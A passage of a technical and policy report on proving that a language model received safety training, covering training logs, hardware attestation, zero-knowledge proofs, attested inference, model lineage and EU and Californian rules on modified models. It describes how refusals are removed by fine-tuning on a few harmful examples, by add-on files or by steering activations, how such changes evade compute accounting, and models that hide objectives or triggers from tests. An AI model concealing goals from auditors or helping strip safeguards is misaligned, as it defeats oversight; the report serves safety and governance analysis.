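$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \leq \delta$$

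where *W*′ is the verifier's result, *W* is the logged checkpoint and *d* is the distance between them. The tolerance δ is necessary because two runs of the same training on different hardware do not give exactly the same weights.

Suppose a developer uses this method for a job the size of Bianchi and colleagues' safety training, with four passes of 156 steps each, and saves a checkpoint every 12 steps. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the 52 checkpoints take up about 730 gigabytes. A verifier who checks the two largest jumps in each pass repeats 96 of the 624 steps, or about 15%.

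Safety training starts from an existing model, so the log also needs a proof for the starting weights. Otherwise someone could take another company's finished model, train it for a few steps and claim to have made it. Each earlier stage needs its own proof. If an honest developer's proofs for three stages each pass 95% of the time, independently, all three pass about 86% of the time.

Jia and colleagues designed the method mainly for disputes over who owns a model, so they aimed to make forging a log take at least as much computation as the training itself. Other researchers later found weaknesses in the scheme. The aim also fits safety training poorly, because safety training takes little computation and a developer may have other reasons to skip it. A developer might want to keep its model from refusing harmless requests, and be willing to spend the computation needed for a convincing forgery.

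### Fixing the data in advance

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal. Their verifier should be able to catch a trainer who used different data from the data it declared, however much computing the trainer spent on the deception. A dishonest trainer could choose convenient starting weights, or design examples that push the weights wherever it likes. To prevent this, they make the random choices in training depend on the data:

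$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

*H* computes a digest, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*a*</sub> are the training examples, and ∘ means joining end to end. The trainer can pick *s*<sub>rand</sub>, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. The resulting seed, *s*, fixes both the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one example produces an unrelated order, so the trainer cannot know what the weights will be when a given example comes up.

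A later stage of training, such as safety training, starts from the previous stage's weights and needs a new seed only for the order of its data. This works if the dataset is large enough that the trainer cannot try seeds until it gets an order it likes. Ten examples have only about 3.6 million possible orders, and a 32-bit number allows more than 4 billion attempts.

The verifier also needs to know that the trainer really used the declared data. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than other text. They measure this as

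$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where 𝓛 is the loss, *d* is a training example, *W* is a checkpoint and *D*<sub>*v*</sub> is a set of examples that the trainer left out of training. If the average loss on the left-out examples is 3.2 and the loss on *d* is 2.9, the result is 0.3. The figure typically peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then fades. The verifier can therefore take a sample of the declared examples and see whether the peaks appear in the right places.

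The main experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, which the researchers trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the training. This check exposed a log that joined two separate runs, and another with invented checkpoints between two real ones. The runs started from random weights, so they are weak evidence about a short safety-training run on a finished model.

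The test cannot detect examples that the trainer never declared, because the verifier does not have them. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared data from a different source to one part of a run, the test did not detect it. An unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition, and repeating that part of the run confirmed it. The researchers acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places, or a small change to the weights. These gaps are serious for a proof of safety training because a few harmful examples can undo that training, although the researchers did not test the addition of harmful examples.

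The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training, so nobody can fix it in advance. A developer could use the method for training on example answers, but not for the later stage in which OpenAI and Meta trained their models on human feedback. The verifier also has to see the data, the weights and the code, which companies may want to keep secret.

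### Having the hardware sign

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter with ordinary software. The hardware can sign a statement about what ran there, using a key that stays inside. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, train a model in such an area and have it sign

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{"PoT"},\, h(M),\, h(M_{ar}),\, h(D),\, h(T)\big) \quad \text{where } M = \text{Train}(D, T, M_{ar})$$

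*M* is the trained model, *M*<sub>*ar*</sub> describes its architecture (the number and types of its layers), *D* is the dataset and *T* is the training settings. *h* computes a digest, *sk* is the secret key, and PoT is the proof of training. The hardware also signs a digest of the training program. The verifier doesn't need the weights or the data, and can trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the developer.

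Duddu and colleagues tested this on models with at most 15 million weights. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended it to language models by combining a secure Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Their statement about fine-tuning contains the digests of the model before and after, the settings, the dataset and any add-on. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. For common operations, taking and signing the digests added less than 11% to the running time on the same secure hardware.

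They leave out physical attacks on the machine and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing. Leaving out physical attacks matters when a developer attests its own training, because the developer probably controls the building the machine is in.

Hardware may also limit how large a training job can be attested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reports that secure graphics processors could only work alone, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. That limit has since eased. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a newer generation in which several processors exchange data over encrypted links and a verifier can check the whole arrangement. Safety training needs far less hardware than pretraining, so it is more realistic to attest.

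### Proving each step mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning, including the gradient calculations, so a verifier can check the training without seeing the weights or the data.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that links the digest of the starting model, the training program, a code that commits the trainer to its dataset, and the digest of the final model. Each LoRA step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check. To make the arithmetic manageable, the proof uses approximations with declared error limits.

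Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic, and in *zkLLMPoT* they describe proving whole training runs as impractical for large language models with current techniques. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needed 882 seconds to prove one step on an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving the 624-step job would take more than six days for the image network, and about 12 years for a 7-billion-weight model if proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights. But proving time varies greatly with the method. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network of about the same size as Kaizen's.

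In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves a test result instead. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. An auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves what its model scored on them. The auditor could choose harmful requests paired with refusals and measure the probability the model assigns to the refusals. The developer cannot train the model for the test because it commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts.

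| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million weights | 882 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Language model with a small add-on | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | One test score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
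| Liang and colleagues | One test score on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Liang and colleagues estimated their times from measurements of the main operations on made-up numbers. The times do not depend on how long the training took, because the proof does not cover the training. The proof would be equally valid for a model that had never had safety training, provided it achieved the score.

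### Four separate claims

Someone who hears that a model has "verified safety training" could easily take this to mean four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the safety-training step | A log that a verifier can repeat, a hardware signature or a zero-knowledge proof |
| The step produced this file | The same proof, if the digest in it matches the file |
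| The step had the intended effect | Tests of the model's answers |
| The effect will last | No reliable certificate exists |

Even a perfect proof of training covers only the first two claims. It establishes that a certain program, given certain data and settings, produced a certain model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for automated decisions in general. A trusted computer can certify that a self-driving car's program processed the sensor readings and produced a given output, but this does not establish that the program stops at stop signs, as its user wants.

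A proof of safety training can be valid whether or not the training was any good. A developer who trained a model to comply with harmful requests could obtain an equally valid proof. Chantasantitam and colleagues demonstrated their fine-tuning attestation on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a dataset that weakened refusals in some experiments but not in others. The signature on the attested run does not show whether the run made the models less safe.

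A digest identifies a dataset without describing it, so it does not help by itself. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside body could sign a certificate vouching for the dataset. A verifier could then establish that the developer had trained on examples experts considered good. But good examples do not guarantee a good result, which also depends on the model and the training settings.

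Evidence about the effect of safety training has to come from testing the finished model. Duddu and colleagues' system can sign a test score together with the digests of the model and the test data. The statement about training contains the same model digest, so the verifier knows that the score and the statement concern the same file. Liang and colleagues' method can establish a score without special hardware. Either way, the evidence covers only performance on one set of questions, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

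It is harder still to verify that a developer trained a model to follow a written set of principles. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to AI chips so that outsiders could verify how people use them. They suggest that such chips might verify that a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a given "constitution" or "model spec", a document that sets out how the developer's models should behave. But they call the practical method, especially one that protects private information, an open problem. One difficulty is that models may not have precisely defined goals. They also doubt that some notions of "safe" are precise enough for a chip to check automatically.

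A claim that the effect will last is about every change that somebody might make later. In symbols, it would be

$$R(M + \Delta) \leq c \quad \text{for every change } \Delta \text{ within the attacker's means}$$

where *R* is the harmfulness rate and *c* is the highest rate the developer promises. A proof of training is about one computation in the past, so it gives no information about any Δ. A developer could attest the results of tampering tests like Hossain and colleagues', but an attacker's next attempt might do more damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that the field still lacks reliable certificates that a safety-trained model will stay safe after local fine-tuning, or after someone merges an add-on into it or compresses it. For ordinary refusal training, the evidence is worse than missing, because the tampering experiments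 show that the promise would usually be false.

### What happens to the digest

Suppose Meta had signed a statement attesting to the safety training of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The statement contains the digest of the released file, *M*, which begins with 7c41. Someone then fine-tunes *M* on ten harmful examples and passes on the result, *M*′. The digests in this example are invented, but the harmfulness rates are those Qi and colleagues measured.

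| File | Digest | Harmfulness rate | Does the signature check out? | Does the digest match the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 7c41… | 0.3% | Yes | Yes |
| *M*′ | e09b… | 50.0% | Yes | No |

The recipient of *M*′ first checks the signature, which is valid because nobody has altered the statement. The recipient then computes the file's digest and gets e09b instead of 7c41. The statement is still true, since Meta ran the training and it produced the file with digest 7c41, but the recipient has a different file. A recipient who checks only the signature could wrongly conclude that *M*′ is the safety-trained model.

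A mismatch between the two digests shows only that the file is different, so it is not evidence of harm. Storing the weights with fewer digits, a common way to make a model smaller, also changes the digest, as would further safety training. The recipient cannot tell from the two digests whether someone changed one weight or all 7 billion, or what the change did.

A matching digest can also mislead. With LoRA, someone can remove the refusals without changing *M* by distributing a small add-on file, which the software combines with *M* when it runs the model. The digest of *M* still matches the statement, so a recipient has to check every file that affects the answers.

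Someone could even attest the harmful fine-tuning by running it in secure hardware. The new statement would record that training on a certain dataset had turned 7c41 into e09b. Together with Meta's statement, it would give *M*′ an unbroken and accurate history that includes safety training. The history would also contain the digest of the ten harmful examples, but a reader could not tell from the digest what the examples were.

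## What the proof is worth once others can change the model

A proof of safety training applies to one file of weights, so it helps only people who can tell that they are using that file. Anyone who downloads the weights can check this by comparing the file's digest, but people who send prompts to a company's server cannot, because the weights never leave the company's machines.

### When users only send prompts

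Outsiders cannot retrain most commercial chatbots, so the remaining doubt is about the provider. It could prove that it safety-trained one model and then serve a different one, either to save money or by mistake. It could also serve the same model after an update that weakened its refusals.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, review 120 studies on the security of models sold as services. They use the term service integrity for what the customer wants here. Apart from a condition on billing, it requires

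$$D\big(S(x),\, M_0(x)\big) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ in } \mathcal{X}$$

*S*(*x*) is the range of answers the service might give to request *x*, with their probabilities, and *M*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the same for the model the customer agreed to pay for. *D* measures how far apart the two are, ε is the difference the customer will accept, and 𝒳 is the set of requests the comparison covers.

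A customer could try to check which model is running by comparing answers, but the result would depend on what they asked. Harmful fine-tuning barely changed GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so a customer who asked only ordinary questions might see no difference between the safety-trained model and one that had lost its refusals. Deliberately provoking bad behaviour can reveal known problems, but it cannot establish which version of a model is running, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See*.

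Attested inference gives more direct evidence. The provider runs the model in a secure area of its hardware, and the hardware signs a statement about the software loaded there. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which that software contains the expected digests of the weights and of two supporting files. The weights arrive separately, and a startup program checks them against the expected digests before letting the server load them.

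In the last section's example, a server that expects the safety-trained file *M*, with digest 7c41, will not load the harmfully fine-tuned version *M*′, with digest e09b. The provider could change the expected digest to e09b, but that would change the software, and the hardware's signed statement would no longer match the version users approved.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) connects this check to a safety test. The developer loads its encrypted model into a secure area, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and code, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the score, *R*, and the digests of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

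When someone later uses the model, a secure area fetches the statement from the log and stops if the loaded model has a different digest. For each prompt *p* and answer *x*, it signs

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(h(M),\, p,\, x,\, R\big)$$

where *h*(*M*) is the model's digest and *sk* is the secret key. The user then has evidence that this answer came from the model that got this score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

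Compressing a model changes its digest. Schnabl and colleagues also address this problem: a secure area can load the original, compress it and sign a statement containing both digests, so others can confirm that the small version came from the large one. They would let a developer audit the small version and deploy the large one, treating the small version's score as an approximation of the large one's. That is a weak point, because compression can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

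Their prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics processor. The price of 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12. The researchers estimate that secure graphics processors could cut the cost to about five times that of ordinary service.

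The user also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one product could then expose the weights or the test questions.

A provider can change a model's behavior while it runs without changing its file. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes this kind of steering, which can involve altering the model's activations or the probabilities of particular words. For example, a provider could load *M*, pass the digest check and then suppress the activation direction that controls refusal. The paper therefore proposes that the signed statement also cover the serving code, the sampling settings and any steering or filtering rules, with a signed log of every change to those rules.

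Some of this is already available. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language model in a secure virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. In *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not offer attested inference through their ordinary model services. His survey left out Microsoft, so it slightly understates what is available. He expects the technique to be ready within two or three years and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the hardware exists.

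Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation.

### When customers can fine-tune

A provider's proof about its base model does not cover the private versions that customers make from it. Each version is a new model, so anyone relying on it needs a record of its fine-tuning and a safety test of the result.

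Jin and colleagues designed a system, AFTUNE, that produces such a record without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes the digest of the base model, then divides the fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. It stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their digests to the customer. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks, which the provider does not learn in advance, and a secure area on the provider's side repeats those calculations and compares the results. The same method covers answers that the finished model gives later, because an honest training run doesn't help the customer if the provider then serves something else.

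How much this proves depends on how many blocks the customer checks. Suppose a run has 1,000 blocks and the provider has tampered with ten. Checking 100 random blocks finds at least one of the altered blocks about 65% of the time, and checking 300 finds one about 97% of the time. Checking only a few blocks will therefore usually catch a provider that cut corners throughout the run, but it can easily miss a few altered steps, which can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

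AFTUNE protects customers from a dishonest provider, but it does not protect the public when a customer uploads harmful examples. If the provider trains on them as agreed, every check will succeed, and the record will accurately link a safety-trained base model to the dangerous model made from it.

The safety test has to cover what the proof does not. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends testing every fine-tuned version and every add-on with the same set of prompts and comparing the results with the base model's. This is how software developers check that an update has not broken something that used to work.

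Signing the test results can cost little. A test with 330 requests and answers averaging 200 tokens produces 66,000 tokens of output. At the speed and price of Schnabl and colleagues' slow prototype, that would take about ten hours and cost less than four dollars. OpenAI and Microsoft already test fine-tuned models before releasing them to customers, so they could attach a signed result to each model's digest. Ansari found that none of the evaluation services he examined signed their results.

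### Release gates and lineage

Companies often build their systems from other people's files, including base models, add-ons and datasets. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic gate that checks each file before the company trains, fine-tunes or deploys with it.

Each file should arrive with signed claims about how its maker produced it and how others can use it safely. The training claims include digests of the data, code, settings and output. The release claims cover the file's format, any program code inside it, malware scan results and a summary of basic tests. The claims contain the file's digest, so nobody can attach the claims for *M* to *M*′. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the file and then allows it, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review.

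In the researchers' example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The model is unsigned, and its file format allows hidden code to run when a program opens it. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it. If the company also opens the model in an isolated test environment and sees unexpected network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

But the gate could still let *M*′ through if the model came with its own valid record, such as the attested history of harmful fine-tuning in the last section's example. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out that someone has compromised a model's behaviour, and they suggest extra testing for high-risk files. The basic tests they list mainly check that a model works, so a company that cares about refusals would have to add its own rule, such as a maximum harmfulness rate on a test whose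 result includes the model's digest.

The proposal is a position paper with an evaluation plan but no results, so it is hard to know how often such a gate would delay legitimate files. These delays could be a serious drawback at first, since few models come with signed records and the gate treats missing evidence as a reason for caution.

The record of a model's ancestry, or lineage, is more useful after something goes wrong. If *M* refuses harmful requests and *M*′ does not, the lineage records the step between them and the digest of the data used in it. An investigator who obtains the dataset can check it against the digest and read it. Without the lineage, the investigator would have to work out from the weights alone which model *M*′ came from and how it was changed.

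### When copies of the weights circulate

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and gets the digest 7c41 can rely on whatever the developer has proved about *M*, including any signed test results. They still have to check for add-on files, and their software settings may differ from those in the test. Most people who download a popular model don't want to remove its safeguards, so the proof is useful to them.

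The proof places no obligation on anyone who has a copy of *M*. A person who fine-tunes *M* for fraud can run the result at home without passing a check or showing anyone a signature. Ansari notes that when a model runs on a consumer's machine with no network supervisor, there is no shared system through which anyone could monitor it.

A proof can be worth more if what it proves is harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of the pretraining data was harder to undo, so someone who receives a derivative of a filtered model could learn something from a proof of the filtering. But that proof would have to cover all of pretraining, which is far harder to attest than safety training.

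Controlled deployment would keep the weights from circulating freely. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting a model so that only approved chips can decrypt it, and only with particular safeguards in place. The chips would log where the weights had gone, so a developer could prove that nobody had run the model without those safeguards. The developer could let a foreign government use the model privately on such chips without being able to change or share it.

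This works only while the weights stay on approved chips. If they are allowed to leave, others can fine-tune them. Petrie and colleagues think fine-tuning would probably add no more ability than a tenfold increase in computing would, so regulators could allow for it with a safety margin. Their argument concerns limits on what models can do, and a similar margin would not protect refusals, because removing them takes almost no computing.

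### When a rival wants assurance

Competing developers, or the governments behind them, might agree to safety-train their models and ask each other for proof. But the developer giving the proof would also be the one most able to make it irrelevant. It could attest to the training of *M*, fine-tune a copy into *M*′ the same afternoon and use *M*′ for its own work, while the statement about *M* remained true.

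Monitoring how much computing the developer uses would not reveal this. Petrie and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which a developer produces signed records of everything its chips did and shows that they add up to the chips' full capacity. This could expose a large secret training run, but fine-tuning on ten examples uses far too little computing to show up. For a model with 7 billion weights, it takes about 8 seconds on one processor, by the estimate earlier in this report. A data centre with 1,000 processors has about 2.6 billion processor-seconds in a month. If the records account for 99% of them, the remaining 1% is enough to repeat the fine-tuning about 3 million times. Fine-tuning a model 150 times as large would take about 20 minutes, so the same 1% would still allow more than 20,000 runs.

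Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI have trouble detecting even much larger training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could split a large training job among small data centres, and that a government running the data centres might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. It questions whether an agreement could safely exempt sites with only hundreds of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that spreading development across sites would make searches for hidden clusters of chips less effective, but argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip could still work.

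Whistleblowers may be the best of these options for detecting a secret fine-tuning run, because the people who order it and use the result would know about it no matter how little computing it took.

The other option is to check continuously which model is running. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could issue signed receipts for the answers they compute as well as for training. Training *M*′ takes seconds, but using it for a large research programme or millions of customers would occupy many processors for a long time. If every declared processor had to report the digest of the model it was running, the developer would struggle to use *M*′ at scale without also hiding the processors that ran it.

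Hardware checks would miss small-scale use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics processor, and Petrie and colleagues regard restrictions on small amounts of computing as largely futile. A government might also defeat the hardware itself. Ansari rated 17 of his 20 methods inadequate against a state that runs its own AI service. He rated attested inference, one of the other three, only partly effective because a state could compromise the manufacturer's signing keys.

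Slow detection would also undermine the incentive to keep an agreement. In Petrie and colleagues' simple model of a race between states, an agreement is stable if others detect cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning. The participants must also believe that uncoordinated AI development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and must not value winning far above the existing balance of power. Their model covers cheating to win a race for dominance, whereas removing an AI system's refusals may bring a much smaller advantage. But an agreement about safety training would be unusually easy to break, since removing the training takes little fine-tuning and the developer can delete the evidence.

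### Is attested training worth having?

In each situation, the proof has to be combined with different evidence.

| Who relies on the proof | What the proof shows | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sending prompts to a provider's model | The provider produced a safety-trained file | Continuing evidence that the server runs that file with the declared settings |
| Someone using a customer's fine-tuned version | The base model had safety training | A record of the fine-tuning, a safety test of the new version and evidence that it is the one running |
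| Someone with an unmodified copy of the weights | This file came from safety training | A digest check, a check for add-ons and test results for the file |
| Someone with a derivative model | An ancestor of this file had safety training | A record of every later change and a new safety test |
| The public, worried about misuse of open weights | The developer did the training before release | Safeguards that survive retraining, which nobody can yet provide for refusals |
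| A rival developer or government | The developer made a safety-trained file at one time | Continuing evidence of which models run on all of its hardware |

For open-weight models, one can reasonably argue that proof of safety training is close to worthless. The people who most need to be stopped will never present the proof, and a few examples are enough to undo the training it certifies. A developer could also mislead the public by advertising a "verified safe" model whose safeguards it knows others will remove within days.

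The argument is right about deliberate misuse, but it leaves out people who use unmodified copies and people who investigate when something goes wrong. A matching digest protects users from a tampered copy. A signed history helps establish who changed what, which is relevant to the separate question of legal responsibility. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator proving in court that the model in control during an accident was the one that had passed the audit.

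But most of these benefits do not require a proof of training. A developer can publish a digest of its model with an ordinary signature, and users can then detect any change. An attested test gives them better evidence of how the model behaves than an attested training run does. For an ordinary user, proof that the training took place adds little to the signed digest and the attested test.

Proof of training adds more where tests are weak. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of testing can establish that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test gives the same answers as a model without one. Testing also cannot rule out a planted trigger that no test happens to include. If auditors could inspect all the training data and verify that the developer used nothing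 else, they would have some evidence about hidden behaviour that tests cannot supply. Current methods fall short of this, since Choi and colleagues' checks could miss small amounts of undeclared data. Auditors would also need to examine each later round of fine-tuning in the same way.

Ansari defends a narrower claim about proofs of identity. Someone who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals and any other safeguard that depends on the model's own behaviour. But if they run the altered model on a platform that attests its models, the change will show up. Separate filters, usage limits and the power to close an account can survive fine-tuning too.

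The reasoning is sound, but it follows almost directly from what a digest is, and it depends entirely on somebody controlling the platform. Ansari's ratings are judgements, not experimental results, and he rated attested inference as it might work once providers offer it. Oddly, he considers attested inference adequate against a fine-tuner with moderate resources but only partly effective against one with few, though the weaker opponent should be no harder to catch. A second rater rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness for use and agreed exactly with Ansari on five.

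An identity check on a controlled platform establishes that the model has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change was harmful. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability. Open loss of refusal can be tested this way, by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. But if a model gives no harmful answers to 330 random requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence, and the result covers only requests like those in the test.

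For the harder claims, Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine the model's internals as well, including how they differ before and after training. They cite research in which simple classifiers trained on a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They acknowledge that outside auditors rarely get the access this requires, and that methods for interpreting models are not mature enough to settle the matter alone.

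Derivatives of open-weight models are a good place to try this, because anyone with the original and the derivative can compare them. But auditors would have to choose carefully what to measure. An auditor who checked only whether a model's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would have approved Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which complied with harmful requests anyway.

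## Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a developer publishes a safety-trained model, a stranger fine-tunes away its refusals, and a third person uses the result for fraud. The fraudster has broken the law whatever software they used. The duties of the developer and the stranger before the fraud are less clear. The European Union's rules on AI models put nearly all the duties on whoever trained the original model, and the stranger will almost never have any.

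### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Under guidelines published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the change is significant. The Commission presumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and describes the cases that exceed it as exceptional.

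Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than the threshold. By the earlier estimate, pretraining Llama-2-7b-Chat took about 80 million times as much computing as fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, so the fine-tuning run would have to be about 27 million times as long for whoever ran it to become a provider. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered biological knowledge was much longer, but it would still have had to be about 600 times as long to reach the threshold.

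According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>. The ten-example run took about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, roughly 33 million times fewer than the lower threshold.

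The amount of computing only creates a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying test, applied case by case, is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a very capable model's refusals arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, however little computing it takes, but this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's FAQ, under which modifiers become providers only above the computing threshold.

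The amount of computing used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to whether someone has added to its abilities, because most abilities come from long training, but it is a bad guide to whether someone has removed its refusals. Lowering the threshold would not help much, since one low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten examples would also cover every business that fine-tunes a model on its old customer-service answers. A trigger based on the effect, such as a large rise in the harmfulness rate on a standard test, would better distinguish removing refusals from ordinary fine-tuning. But small firms would then have to run the test, and regulators would have to choose one that fine-tuned models could not pass by accident.

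Becoming a provider would require little of the stranger anyway. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier's duties cover only the modification, and the Commission's FAQ describes them as mainly documentation. Someone who retrains a model to commit fraud will not file documents about it. The duties make more sense for a company that adapts a model heavily and then sells it.

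### What the original developer has to foresee

The threshold does not apply to the company that made the model. Orrick notes that all of that company's later training, including fine-tuning after release, counts as part of the same model. A company whose own update weakens its model's refusals therefore cannot treat the weakened version as a new model or as someone else's.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, deals with tampering more directly. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk commit to safety measures that hold up well enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model. A developer that publishes weights can hardly meet this commitment with refusal training, because nobody can yet make refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them.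 It could still try to show that the model would not be too dangerous without refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, or leave the dangerous knowledge out of pretraining.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The operation count includes fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model, so developers cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The wording is less clear about a stranger who spends eight seconds fine-tuning such a model on ten examples. Nearly all the computing would be the original developer's, and it would be odd for the law to give the stranger the duties of a large AI company.

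Neither the Code nor the Californian law lists models that are too dangerous to publish, and developers mostly decide that for themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the think tank CFG, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It also found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions.

### DeepSeek's separate approval for open weights

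By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve was Chinese, although Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that DeepSeek, one of these Chinese companies, did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing its v3.2 model.

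On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The company will now approve its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, so a model approved for the first is not automatically approved for the second, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It assigns a tier in each area instead of relying on an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

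| Tier | The model's level in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, a test without outside filters and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin |

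DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it treats as unacceptable, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) reports the conditions for L2 in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adding that DeepSeek will consider releasing L2 models in stages and will favour protections that still work after release. Cheng gives the test without filters as a condition for L2, but according to other reports, including TechNode's, it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to publish.

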